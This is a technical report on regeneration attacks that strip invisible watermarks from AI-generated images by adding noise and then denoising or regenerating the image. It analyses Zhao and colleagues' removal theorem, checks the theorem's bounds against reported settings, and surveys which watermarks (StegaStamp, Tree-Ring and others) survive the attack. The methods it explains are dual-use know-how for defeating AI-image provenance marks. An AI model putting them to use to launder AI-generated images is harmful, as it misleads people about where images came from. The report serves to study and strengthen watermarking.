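# Regeneration attacks: removing invisible image watermarks by noising and generative reconstruction

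## How invisible watermarks work and how regeneration attacks them

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image that a viewer does not notice but a matching detector can read. In a regeneration attack, the attacker adds random noise to the marked image, or to a compressed representation of it, then uses a denoiser or a generative model to rebuild a clean picture. The new picture shows much the same scene, but its fine detail comes from the model, and the hidden signal is often lost. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published at NeurIPS in 2024) describes the attack in general form and proves that it defeats any watermark that changes an image little enough relative to the noise.

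The attack matters because companies now use these marks to tell people which pictures came from an AI model. A label in the file's metadata can do the same job, but metadata often disappears by accident, and anyone can strip it on purpose (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). A mark in the pixels stays with the picture. Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, had been added to more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). In August 2026 Google made its visible watermarks optional and kept the invisible one, so more now depends on the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Designers of new watermarks now test their own work against regeneration, as in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026).

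### Hiding and reading a message

A pixel-level watermark slightly changes an image's pixel values, usually to encode a message of k bits. The message may identify the model that generated the image or the user who requested it, according to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025). An embedder takes the original image x, the message and often a secret key, and returns a watermarked image x_w.

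The simplest watermarking method overwrites the least significant bit of each chosen pixel value. This changes the value by at most one level out of 256, which is too little to see, but ordinary image processing scrambles the bits. Sturdier methods convert the image into frequency components and alter those, which spreads each bit of the message over a wide area. Since the late 2010s, many designers have trained neural networks to embed watermarks. In HiDDeN, an early example, one network writes the message into the image and another reads it back, and the training penalises both wrong bits and visible change. Later systems simulate photography, cropping or compression during training so that the second network learns to recover the message after such changes.

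The reading network, or extractor, returns k bits for any image, marked or not. The detector therefore checks whether those bits match the secret message more often than chance would explain. It counts the matches and declares a watermark when the count reaches a threshold τ.

Suppose the message has 32 bits. On an unmarked image, Zhao and colleagues assume, each extracted bit behaves like a fair coin toss, so about 16 of the 32 will match. There are 2³², or about 4.29 billion, equally likely strings, and 43.1 million of them agree with the message in 23 or more places. An unmarked image thus reaches 23 matches by chance 1.003% of the time. Zhao and colleagues use 23 as their threshold for 32-bit marks. Moving the threshold by a bit or two changes the odds a good deal:

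| Matches required out of 32 | Chance that an unmarked image passes | Wrong bits a marked image can have and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 23 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 24 | 0.35% | 8 |
| 26 | 0.03% | 6 |

The right-hand column shows the attacker's margin. With a threshold of 23, ten wrong bits are enough for an attack to succeed. Erasing the message completely, so that every bit is random, would make 16 bits wrong on average.

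Longer messages need a smaller share of matches, because the share of bits that match by chance varies less. For a 96-bit mark, Zhao and colleagues require 59 matches, about 61% of the bits, against 72% for 32 bits. (By the same arithmetic, 59 matches would flag about 1.6% of unmarked images, a little more than the 1% they aim for.) The coin-toss assumption may not hold, because an extractor may favour certain bits on ordinary photographs. Cao and colleagues therefore describe adjusting the threshold on real unmarked images until the detector meets a target false-positive rate. A 1% rate is also high for a public service, since it would flag 10,000 of every million unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues calibrate the detectors in their comparison to 0.1%.

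### Invisibility, errors and the attacker

Zhao and colleagues call a watermark Δ-invisible on an image x if the distance between x and its marked version x_w is at most Δ. Their proof uses the ℓ2, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' values. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the watermark changes every value by a single level (1/255), the distance is about 3.5.

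The ℓ2 distance measures only pixel change. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, though few viewers would notice. A watermark can therefore be hard to see and still change the image by more than any small Δ. Semantic watermarks exploit this by producing a different picture with the same kind of content.

A detector makes a false positive when it flags an unmarked image and a false negative when it misses a marked one. Zhao and colleagues write ε₁ and ε₂ for the respective rates of these errors. Raising the detection threshold lowers ε₁ and raises ε₂. A detector can avoid all false negatives by flagging every image, so neither rate means much alone. Before an attack, a good scheme keeps both near zero. The attacker wants any threshold that still catches most marked images to also flag many unmarked ones. The attacked image must also stay close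 in quality to the original unmarked image, since otherwise destroying the image would count as a success.

In this threat model, the attacker has the watermarked image and can use unlimited computing power and any outside knowledge, including public generative models. They do not know the watermarking scheme, the key or the detector, and they cannot query the detector, so they never learn whether an attempt worked.

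Other attacks from the same period assume more about the attacker. Zhao and colleagues mention one that trains a substitute detector and then fools it, and another that builds stand-ins for the secret key and needs to know which watermarking method is in use. A removal method that works without such knowledge is a greater threat to the defender. However, some real attackers have more access than the threat model assumes. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that since 7 October 2026 anyone has been able to check a file for SynthID marks from four companies. The service bars bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

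### Damaging, cleaning and regenerating

Before regeneration, attackers had two broad options. The first, which Zhao and colleagues call destructive, treats the watermark as part of the image and damages the image until the mark stops working. Attackers can do this with heavy JPEG compression, strong changes of brightness or contrast, or added Gaussian noise. Enough damage removes most marks, but it also visibly degrades the picture. The second, constructive option treats the watermark as a blemish to clean off by blurring or denoising the image. The picture may stay presentable, but sturdier watermarks tend to survive. Denoisers can miss a mark spread out in broad, smooth patterns because it does not look much like noise.

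Designers then trained their watermarks against the known attacks of both kinds, and attackers looked for new ones. Regeneration puts the two options together. The attacker damages the image deliberately with noise whose statistics are known exactly, and then cleans up that damage with a tool built for the purpose. In one line:

x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + N(0, σ²I))

Here x_w is the marked image and φ is the embedding function, which turns the image into a list of d numbers. These may be the pixel values or a compressed representation. N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each of the d coordinates, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The regeneration function A turns the noisy list back into an image, x̂. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same image give slightly different images.

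The noise removes the watermark. A's output depends on the marked image only through the noisy embedding, so if the noise has hidden the difference between the marked and unmarked images, no later processing can recover it. The removal theorem relies on this fact, which also explains why A needs no information about watermarks.

Noise that hides a mark at each individual pixel may not hide it completely, because a detector built to look for the pattern can combine faint evidence from every pixel. To guarantee that no detector can find the mark, the noise level σ has to be comparable to the mark's total size in the embedding, which is a strong reason to choose an embedding in which the mark is small.

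### The three versions

Zhao and colleagues choose φ and A in three ways. In the simplest, φ leaves the image unchanged, so the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels. A can then be any image denoiser, from classical algorithms that compare similar patches of the picture to neural networks trained on noisy photographs.

The other two versions use generative models. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. They are trained to make the rebuilt image match the original closely. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each image a distribution of possible latent points, with a mean and a variance, and one point is picked from it at random. Training also pulls these distributions towards a standard shape, so that nearby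 points decode to similar images.

In the VAE version of the attack, φ is the encoder and A is the decoder. The VAE samples the latent representation at random, which already supplies noise, so the attacker adds none. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used VAEs built for image compression, which learn to discard detail that takes many bits to store. The resulting pictures score well on pixel-by-pixel measures but look somewhat blurred. Because a VAE's noise level varies with the image, the removal theorem does not strictly cover this version unless the attacker also adds some fixed noise.

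A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It trains on real images with varying amounts of added Gaussian noise, from a trace to enough to obscure the image completely, and learns to estimate the original. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Because this is slow on full-size images, latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on the latent representation of a VAE trained beforehand, and the VAE's decoder turns the finished latent into an image.

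For the attack, the useful property of a diffusion model is that denoising can begin partway. The attacker encodes the marked image into a latent z₀ and adds noise up to an intermediate step t*:

z_t* = √α(t*) · z₀ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and α(t) is a fixed schedule that falls from 1 at t = 0 (no noise) towards 0 at t = 1 (all noise). The diffusion model then denoises from t* back to zero, as it would from the same point when generating an image, and the decoder converts the result into pixels. The formula shrinks z₀ as well as adding noise, but dividing by √α(t*) recovers the general form of the attack, with σ = √((1 − α(t*))/α(t*)). Choosing t* therefore sets the noise level. For example, σ is 1/3 when α(t*) is 0.9 and 1 when α(t*) is 0.5.

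### Why the scene comes back and the mark does not

Encoding weakens many watermarks even before noise is added. A model trained on natural images has learned to represent how those images differ from each other, and an artificial pattern mostly falls outside those differences. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised encoder that keeps only d "natural" directions out of the n directions in pixel space. A natural image passes through unchanged, but a watermark that resembles random noise, spread evenly over all n directions, keeps on average only d/n of its squared length. If d is a fiftieth of n, the watermark shrinks to about a seventh of its original length, and correspondingly less noise will hide it.

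Denoising then fills in what the noise has covered. The outline of a face or a horizon involves large, coordinated differences among many pixels, so it stays recognisable under noise that hides fine texture. The model uses the outline to generate texture typical of such a scene. An enormous number of faint patterns would fit the same outline, so the new texture has almost no chance of containing the watermark's particular pattern.

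The argument assumes that the watermark is unlike the content of natural images, and a designer can try to make it more similar. Regeneration would not shrink a pattern that lay within the directions in which natural images vary. Zhao and colleagues concede that a watermark built to exploit the encoder's weak points, where a tiny change in pixels causes a large change in the latent, would resist versions of the attack that use that encoder, though not the plain denoising version. Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark, goes further by putting its signal in the random noise from which the image is generated, so the watermark helps determine what the scene looks like.

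The model also does not separate the watermark from the picture, so fine detail is lost along with the mark and replaced with detail that is plausible but not necessarily accurate. As t* rises, the loss spreads from texture to small objects and eventually to the layout of the scene. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in an earlier use of the same procedure, which turned rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures. With more noise, the results looked more like photographs and less like the user's strokes. With no noise the attack returns the marked image, and at the other extreme it produces a realistic image unrelated to the input.

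A usable attack needs a t* between these extremes, and for a strong enough watermark there may not be a good one. *WaTeRFlow* (2025), which studies whether marks survive when a model turns an image into video, reports that large amounts of noise can suppress watermarks but damage the picture so badly that the attack loses much of its practical value. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) describes later attacks meant to reduce this trade-off by steering the reconstruction with information about the input's content and layout. In theory, steering could also bring the mark back, since anything taken from the marked image without noise might carry it.

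### A defence turned into an attack

The diffusion version closely follows a method for protecting image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, carefully computed changes that people don't notice but that make a neural network misclassify them. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed DiffPure, which cleans every incoming image before classification by adding a small amount of noise and then denoising the result with a diffusion model. Against a standard suite of attacks, DiffPure beat the best classifiers trained on adversarial examples by up to 5.44 percentage points of accuracy on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and up to 7.68 points on ImageNet. Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), and others soon applied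 it to audio and three-dimensional data.

Adversarial perturbations and pixel-level watermarks are both small, deliberate changes to an image that a machine responds to and a person overlooks, so a procedure that removes one should also remove the other. The attacker adds the hidden pattern in Nie's setting, while the defender adds it in Zhao's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but claim a different use and a stronger guarantee.

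Purification and watermark removal have different requirements. Purification succeeds if the classifier gets the label right, even if details such as a cat's whiskers change. Someone removing a watermark usually wants to keep the particular picture, which limits how much noise they can add. Watermark removal also needs a stronger theoretical result. Nie and colleagues proved that as noise increases, the distributions of perturbed and clean images get steadily closer in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their result doesn't establish how close the two must be at a given noise level. To conclude that no detector can tell marked images from unmarked ones, one needs to quantify the errors that every detector must make. Zhao and colleagues derive this quantity from Δ, σ and the amount by which the embedding shrinks or stretches the mark.

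## What the removal guarantee proves, and under what conditions

The removal theorem concerns a detector's two error rates after an attack. Take an image x and its marked version x_w, and regenerate both. A detector receives one of the two results and has to decide whether it came from x_w. Here ε₁ is the chance that it flags the regenerated clean image, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses the regenerated marked one. For a non-increasing function f, Zhao and colleagues call an attack *f-certified-watermark-free* if every possible detector has

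ε₂ ≥ f(ε₁)

"Every possible detector" includes one with the secret key, unlimited computing power and its own copies of x and x_w.

The property comes in degrees, depending on f. If f is zero everywhere, every attack meets the condition. The strongest possible guarantee is f(ε₁) = 1 − ε₁, which means that detection is no better than random guessing. For example, a detector that flags 1% of images at random misses 99% of the marked ones.

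For regeneration attacks, Zhao and colleagues prove (as their Theorem 4.3) that

ε₂ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Δ is the upper limit on the pixel distance between x and x_w, and σ is the noise level. L, the local Lipschitz factor, describes what the embedding does to this particular watermark on this particular image:

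‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x_w − x‖

The watermark's size in the embedding is therefore at most LΔ. For a given ε₁, the guarantee depends only on how this bound compares with the noise.

### The proof

Adding noise turns φ(x) and φ(x_w) into two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and centres at most LΔ apart. Given one noisy point, a detector has to determine which distribution it came from.

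The best detector calculates how much likelier the point is under one distribution than under the other, and flags it when this ratio passes a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate has a lower miss rate. For two round Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio depends only on the point's position along the line joining their centres, so the d-dimensional problem reduces to one dimension.

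Dividing by σ leaves the detector with a single number Y, drawn from N(0, 1) if the image was clean and from N(μ, 1) if it was marked, where μ is at most LΔ/σ. The detector flags the image when Y exceeds a cutoff c, which must be Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) for a false positive rate of ε₁. It misses a marked image with probability Φ(c − μ). Setting μ to its maximum gives the formula in the theorem, and a smaller μ only raises the miss rate.

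The bound so far applies to detectors that work on the noisy embedding, but it also holds for detectors that work on the finished picture. If a detector beat the bound on finished pictures, running A on a noisy embedding and then applying that detector would give an equally good test for noisy embeddings, which the lemma rules out.

In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues mistakenly print σ² instead of σ as the divisor in the rescaling step. The theorem has the right form, but using the formula from the proof would give wrong numbers. For example, with LΔ = 0.49, σ = 0.57 and a 1% false positive rate, it would give a bound of 79% instead of 93%.

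Most of this argument comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results computed from personal data without revealing whose data was used. Random noise hides which of two databases produced a result when the databases differ in one person's record. Zhao and colleagues take the error curve and the rule about later processing from *Gaussian differential privacy*, a framework by Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su, and replace the two databases with the clean and watermarked images.

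### How much noise the bound needs

| Noise level σ | Marked images that any detector must miss, at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × LΔ | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1.16 × LΔ | 93% | 98.7% |
| LΔ / 2 | 63% | 86% |
| LΔ / 4 | 5% | 18% |
| LΔ / 5 | 0.4% | 3% |

When the noise is a little larger than the watermark, detection is barely better than guessing, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the noise shrinks. At a 1% false positive rate, cutting the noise from 1.16LΔ to 0.25LΔ lowers the guaranteed minimum miss rate from 93% to 5%. At 0.1LΔ, it is effectively zero.

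The bound also applies to one picture at a time. Suppose a detector is given m regenerated pictures, and it is known that either all of them carried the mark or none did. Combining their evidence multiplies the ratio LΔ/σ by √m. At σ = 1.16LΔ, the bound falls from 93% for one picture to about 2% for a set of 25. A company could in principle use this to check whether an account was posting its model's output.

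### The guarantee on image quality

The removal theorem holds for any A, including one that ignores its input and returns a blank page. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a second result, Theorem 4.4, about the picture. Suppose that A, given the noised embedding of the *unmarked* original, returns an image within ℓ2 distance ξ of that original with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the noised embedding of the marked version, A then comes within the same distance of the original with probability at least 1 − δ̃, where

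δ̃ = min over v of { δeᵛ + Φ(LΔ/2σ − vσ/LΔ) − eᵛΦ(−LΔ/2σ − vσ/LΔ) }

The minimisation simplifies to δ̃ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + LΔ/σ). This is the removal curve again, for much the same reason. If two Gaussians overlap heavily, an outcome that is rare under one (here, a bad reconstruction) cannot be very common under the other. If A fails on 1% of attempts with the clean image, it fails on at most 7% with the marked one at σ = 1.16LΔ. At σ = LΔ/4 the limit rises to 95%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee, though the reconstruction may well be fine.

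The guarantee depends mostly on the condition about the unmarked original. The theorem transfers whatever quality A already has at that noise level, so if A cannot restore a clean image from that much noise, ξ is large and the guarantee is weak. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to prove a worst-case ξ for modern neural denoisers, so the quality has to be checked image by image.

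For total-variation denoising, a classical method that smooths an image while keeping its edges, the mean squared error shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows, if σ is fixed. However, a watermark that changes each pixel by a given typical amount has a total size Δ that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. An attacker who works directly on the pixels therefore has to raise σ at the same rate to keep the removal guarantee.

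### Can both guarantees hold at once?

The two theorems are useful together only if some noise level is high enough to hide the mark and low enough for A to restore the picture. Zhao and colleagues do not calculate whether such a level exists for a real watermark. The calculation below is this report's own and uses only their formulas and reported settings.

Three of the four watermarks tested have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 40 decibels. PSNR measures how close two images are pixel by pixel. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, 40 dB corresponds to a mean squared difference of 0.0001, or a typical change of 0.01 per value. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so Δ is √(786,432 × 0.0001), or about 8.9.

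If the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels, L is 1 and the 93% bound requires σ to be about 10, which is ten times the range from black to white. No denoiser could recover the picture from that. Even the 5% bound requires σ to be about 2.2. Noise with σ = 0.1 covers a photograph in heavy grain and is ten times the watermark's typical change at any one pixel, but LΔ/σ is still 89. At that ratio the theorem guarantees nothing, because a detector that held both original images could tell the two cases apart almost without error.

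The diffusion attack adds its noise in the latent space, where the watermark may be much smaller. The largest noise level in the experiments was 0.57. At that level, the 93% bound holds only if LΔ is at most 0.49, so the encoder would have to shrink the watermark to about an eighteenth of its pixel size. The idealised encoder described earlier, which keeps one direction in fifty, would shrink it only to a seventh, leaving LΔ at about 1.25 and the bound at about 55%. Real encoders also stretch and rescale their latent values, so finding the actual bound requires measuring distances in the latent space.

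Zhao and colleagues publish two charts that should settle this question, but the units are inconsistent. One chart compares the theoretical curve with the detector's errors on 500 photographs for DwtDctSvd, the default watermark in Stable Diffusion. It uses L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ. If Δ is the pixel distance, as the theorem defines it, then DwtDctSvd's PSNR of 39.4 dB puts Δ at about 9.5 for a 512 by 512 image and σ at about 11, which is about 19 times the largest noise level in the experiments. The chart makes sense only if Δ instead means distance in the latent space and is no more than 0.49.

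The other chart gives measured distances for all four watermarks, on a pixel axis that runs to 150 and a latent axis that runs to 4. StegaStamp changes images most, and its PSNR of 28.5 dB corresponds to a pixel distance of only about 33 on the 0–1 scale, so the pixel axis seems to use a different scale. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the latent axis has the same units as the noise. If it does, the guaranteed miss rate at the largest noise level is 12% for a watermark with a latent distance of 2 and about one in a million for one with a distance of 4.

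At practical settings, the evidence for removal is mostly empirical. The proof may cover a faint watermark that the encoder shrinks a great deal, but Zhao and colleagues do not show this for any of the four watermarks they tested. The empirical evidence is strong. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding et al., 2025) reports that the top five teams in a 2024 competition removed watermarks from at least 89% of images on average. The DwtDctSvd detector also did worse than the theoretical curve requires, which is consistent with the theorem, but one ordinary detector's failure cannot show where the best possible detector would fail.

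Attacks do better in practice than the proof guarantees, as expected, because the bound must hold even against a detector that has the original image and can subtract it. A real detector doesn't have the original, its designers trained it on other kinds of damage, and it must work from what remains after denoising.

No future detector can do better than the bound where the certificate applies. But if removal has only been observed in experiments, a watermark designer might recover some of the marks by training a new extractor on regenerated images.

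### A bound over whole populations of images

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, prove a related theorem. Zhao and colleagues compare one image with its own marked version. Saberi's detector instead receives a random picture, either from the population of unmarked images or from the population of images marked with a particular key. The distance between the two populations is the Wasserstein distance W: of all the ways to pair up the images in one population with those in the other, take the one with the smallest average ℓ2 distance. After the attack noises an image to step t and denoises it, every detector has

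ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 1 − erf(√α(t) · W / (2√2 · √(1 − α(t))))

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows, and α(t) is the noise schedule. In terms of the equivalent noise level σ, the right-hand side is 1 − erf(W/(2√2σ)). The proof follows the same route: noise makes the two populations overlap, and denoising cannot separate them again. As with Zhao's theorem, any denoiser will do.

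A bound on the sum of the errors is less informative than Zhao's formula for detectors with few false positives. If W equals LΔ and σ is 1.16 times as large, the false positive and miss rates must add up to at least 67%. A detector with 1% false positives must therefore miss at least 66% of marked images, whereas Zhao's formula gives a minimum of 93%. However, W can be smaller than the average distance between an image and its own marked version, because pairing images with marked versions of other images may give a smaller average.

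Saberi and colleagues plot their bound for a practical diffusion model and call its value "considerable" at real-world distances, but their own measurements do not support this at t = 0.2, the setting of their main attack. The smallest average pixel distance they report is 4.19, for the RivaGAN watermark. With their noise schedule spread over 1,000 steps, σ at t = 0.2 is about 0.68, and the bound requires a detector's error rates to add up to only 0.2% or more, which a nearly perfect detector would satisfy. (This arithmetic is not in their paper.) At t = 0.3 this minimum rises to about 5%, but they warn that this much noise may change the picture too much for some uses.

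Even these figures may overstate the guarantee. A distance of 4.19 on their 256 by 256 images matches RivaGAN's usual PSNR if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Diffusion models normally use a scale from −1 to 1, which would double the distance and reduce the 0.2% to almost zero. The true Wasserstein distance could be well below 4.19, which would strengthen the guarantee, but Saberi and colleagues do not calculate it because it takes too much computation. The performance of RivaGAN's actual detector fell most of the way to chance at t = 0.2, so here too the attack works far better than the theorem guarantees.

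### What the theorem leaves out

The shrinkage factor L is easy to calculate from the clean and marked images together. The attacker has only the marked image and knows neither L nor Δ, so they cannot tell whether the certificate applies to their image. To choose σ in advance, they need an upper limit on L that holds for every image and watermark. For noise added to pixels, the limit is 1. For a filter that keeps the k lowest of n frequencies, Zhao and colleagues give √(k/n), but this is only the typical value for a mark that resembles random noise. A mark placed entirely in the low frequencies passes through the filter at full strength, so L = 1.

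For neural encoders, they believe a limit exists but may be far above 1, because a designer could exploit the weak points. They add that every existing watermark they examined shrank substantially in the latent space. Saberi and colleagues, who used a different encoder, found that average distances grew instead, from 4.19 in pixels to 8.47 in the latent space for RivaGAN and from 17 to 118 for StegaStamp. Some of this growth may reflect the scale of that encoder's latent values, since multiplying every latent value by ten also multiplies L by ten. L is therefore informative only alongside the noise level and the normal spread of the latents.

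The proof doesn't cover variational autoencoders (VAEs), because it requires the noise added to the clean and watermarked images to have the same spread. In a VAE, the spread varies with the image and can itself reveal the watermark. In the extreme case Zhao and colleagues describe, the encoder adds noise to the clean image and none to the watermarked one, so a detector can easily tell them apart. Their VAE results are therefore purely empirical.

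The theorem does not rule out detecting the attack itself. In the theorem, a false positive is a *regenerated* clean image that the detector flags. A forensic tool that recognised the traces a diffusion model leaves, and flagged every picture that had been through one, would therefore have a false positive rate of 100%, and the bound would not constrain it. Such a tool might still rarely flag an ordinary photograph straight from a camera. However, it would reveal only that someone had regenerated the picture, not that the picture once carried a watermark.

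Neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring, because these watermarks change the picture so much that Δ is very large.

### How the claim narrowed

Zhao and colleagues have changed the scope of their claim. The abstract of their first version, *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* (June 2023), reports the experimental finding that Stable Diffusion, with no special training, removed "most watermarks". In August 2023 they gave the paper its present title, which includes the words "provably removable", and claimed that all invisible watermarks were vulnerable. The October 2024 version limits the claim to pixel-level watermarks.

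The published paper still describes the guarantee's scope inconsistently. One passage says the attack is guaranteed to remove "any pixel-based invisible watermarks", while the conclusion says "certain invisible watermarks". The conclusion's wording is closer to what the paper proves. StegaStamp is a pixel-level watermark, and so is a mark designed to exploit an encoder's weak points, but either can change an image's embedding by more than the noise can mask while leaving the picture usable.

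## Which watermarks survive regeneration

Because the certificate rarely applies at practical noise levels, only experiments can show which watermarks survive. For the original experiments, Zhao and colleagues took 500 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and generated another 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from users' prompts. They marked the images with four pixel-level schemes:

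- DwtDctSvd changes an image's frequency components by a fixed formula.
- RivaGAN trains its embedding network against a second network that tries to remove the mark.
- SSL adjusts the pixels until a pretrained network's internal description of the picture encodes the message.
- StegaStamp trains on simulated distortions so that its mark survives when someone photographs a printed copy.

StegaStamp carried 96 bits and the others 32. Before any attack, the detectors found the mark in every image.

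Zhao and colleagues compared five ordinary distortions (brightness, contrast, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and blur) with three regeneration attacks, each at five or six strengths. Two of the regeneration attacks used compression VAEs, and the third used Stable Diffusion. Regeneration removed over 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks and left better pictures than the ordinary distortions did. (The paper's introduction gives 98% for RivaGAN, at a PSNR above 30 dB.)

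Later tests gave similar results for these older schemes. In *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, Lee and Cho (2025) recovered on average only 52–61% of RivaGAN's bits and 60–66% of DwtDctSvd's after similar attacks. A 32-bit mark needs about 72% of its bits recovered to pass Zhao's threshold.

### Why StegaStamp held out

StegaStamp was the exception, since only the diffusion attack removed it effectively, and only with a lot of noise. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the mark changes the image. StegaStamp had a PSNR of 28.5 dB, against 40.6 dB for RivaGAN, which means it changed a typical pixel value about four times as much. If the encoder shrinks both marks equally, hiding StegaStamp takes about four times the noise. The larger change also left noticeable blurring in the marked pictures.

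*Disentangle and Drop* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at a moderate noise level, where the diffusion attack corrupted 41% of RivaGAN's bits but only 26% of StegaStamp's. Under Zhao's threshold, a 96-bit mark can still be detected with 38% of its bits corrupted.

Survival depends on more than how much a watermark changes the image. Stable Signature, which adds its mark by retraining the generator's decoder, changes images about as much as StegaStamp does, with a PSNR of 27.8 dB as measured by Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *MetaSeal*. Yet when Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SERUM*, even mild regeneration cut its detection rate to 1.3%. Some of the changes that retraining makes to the image may carry no message. The kind of pattern probably matters too. Printing and photographing a picture destroys fine detail, so StegaStamp's training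 favours broad patterns, which regeneration is also more likely to keep.

### What the quality scores miss

Zhao and colleagues judged the attacked images by PSNR and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and gives identical images a score of 1. The VAE attacks scored higher than the diffusion attack on both measures, even though they blurred the images.

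Blurry reconstructions score higher on PSNR because a smooth average keeps squared error low when detail has been lost. If an attack loses the exact texture of a lawn, filling it with sharp, realistic grass unrelated to the original gives twice the squared error of filling it with a flat average green. This lowers PSNR by 3 dB, although most viewers would prefer the sharp grass.

Both scores also average over the whole picture. If regeneration changes the digits on a distant number plate, the picture contains a false detail, but neither score changes much. An attack can therefore score above 30 dB and still alter something important in the picture.

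### Tree-Ring and semantic watermarks

Tree-Ring, the semantic watermark that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes a pattern of concentric rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. The model then generates an image as usual. Changing the starting noise changes the picture, so the marked image differs throughout from the unmarked one. In Zhao's example, both pictures show an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park, but the scenes are visibly different.

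The detector reads the mark by running generation backwards. It starts from the finished image and repeatedly adds back the noise that the model predicts, assuming that the prediction barely changes from one step to the next. This gives a good but inexact estimate of the starting noise. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Arabi, Feuer and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between estimated and true noise on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated noise scores about 0. The similarity was almost always above 0.5, even though the detector did not know the prompt.

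Zhao and colleagues ran three regeneration attacks on Tree-Ring images they had generated from MS-COCO captions and Stable Diffusion prompts. The detector still found the mark in 99.4–100% of the attacked images. With Δ this large, adding enough noise to satisfy the removal theorem would also erase the scene, and attacks that preserve the scene tend to leave the mark in place.

The comparison with the pixel-level marks was uneven, though, because Tree-Ring was tested against each attack at only one moderate strength, and the diffusion noise was less than half the largest amount used on StegaStamp. Tree-Ring also works only for someone who controls the generator. Lee and Cho describe one scheme, Zodiac, that adds a ring pattern to a finished picture, but it needs many rounds of computation for each image and blends the result with the original to preserve quality.

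### Is a semantic watermark visible?

Zhao and colleagues call Tree-Ring a "visible" watermark because Tree-Ring images lie much further from their unmarked versions, in both pixels and latents, than images with pixel-level watermarks do. They present this visibility as the tradeoff for its robustness. But outside an experiment nobody generates the unmarked version, so viewers have nothing to compare the marked image with and no reason to think another picture would have been more authentic. In the ordinary sense of the word, StegaStamp is more visible, because its blurring shows in the marked image itself.

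A better test is whether someone without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones in general. Some semantic watermarks fail this test. Lee and Cho found visible ring-like artefacts in images from RingID, a stronger successor to Tree-Ring. Arabi and colleagues report that Tree-Ring's pattern also makes the starting noise differ from ordinary random noise in a way an attacker can detect.

Gaussian Shading is the hardest case for Zhao's use of the word "invisible". It encrypts the message, so the bits look random to anyone without the key. In its simplest form, each encrypted bit sets the sign of one value in the starting noise, and the value's size is random. The result looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, so a single marked image follows the same distribution as unmarked images from the same model, and no viewer or statistical test can recognise the mark in it without the key. Yet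 the mark is highly visible by Zhao's measure, because the picture may be as far from an unmarked counterpart as any two pictures from the same prompt are from each other.

A large Δ therefore doesn't make a watermark visible. The trade-off between invisibility and robustness applies when marking an existing picture. A generator can produce many equally acceptable pictures, and the choice among them can encode the message.

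If a company reuses the same noise pattern, the mark can still be detectable across many images, because the average of the marked images may differ from the average of unmarked ones. Arabi and colleagues respond by drawing the starting noise from a large secret collection, ideally using each one only once. The detector then has to find which noise in the collection matches the image. To shorten the search, they divide the collection into groups and add a Fourier pattern that identifies the group.

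### Later tests of the semantic defence

Tree-Ring has done worse in other studies. Li and colleagues detected it in 96–98% of images after VAE attacks but in only 85% after the diffusion attack. Lee and Cho detected it in just 45–54% after either kind of attack. Lee and Cho's version seems to have been weaker to begin with, since they missed the watermark in 4–6% of images before any attack and in about half after JPEG compression, which hardly affected Zhao's version. The difference in setup probably explains much of the gap, so the low figures are weak evidence about regeneration in particular.

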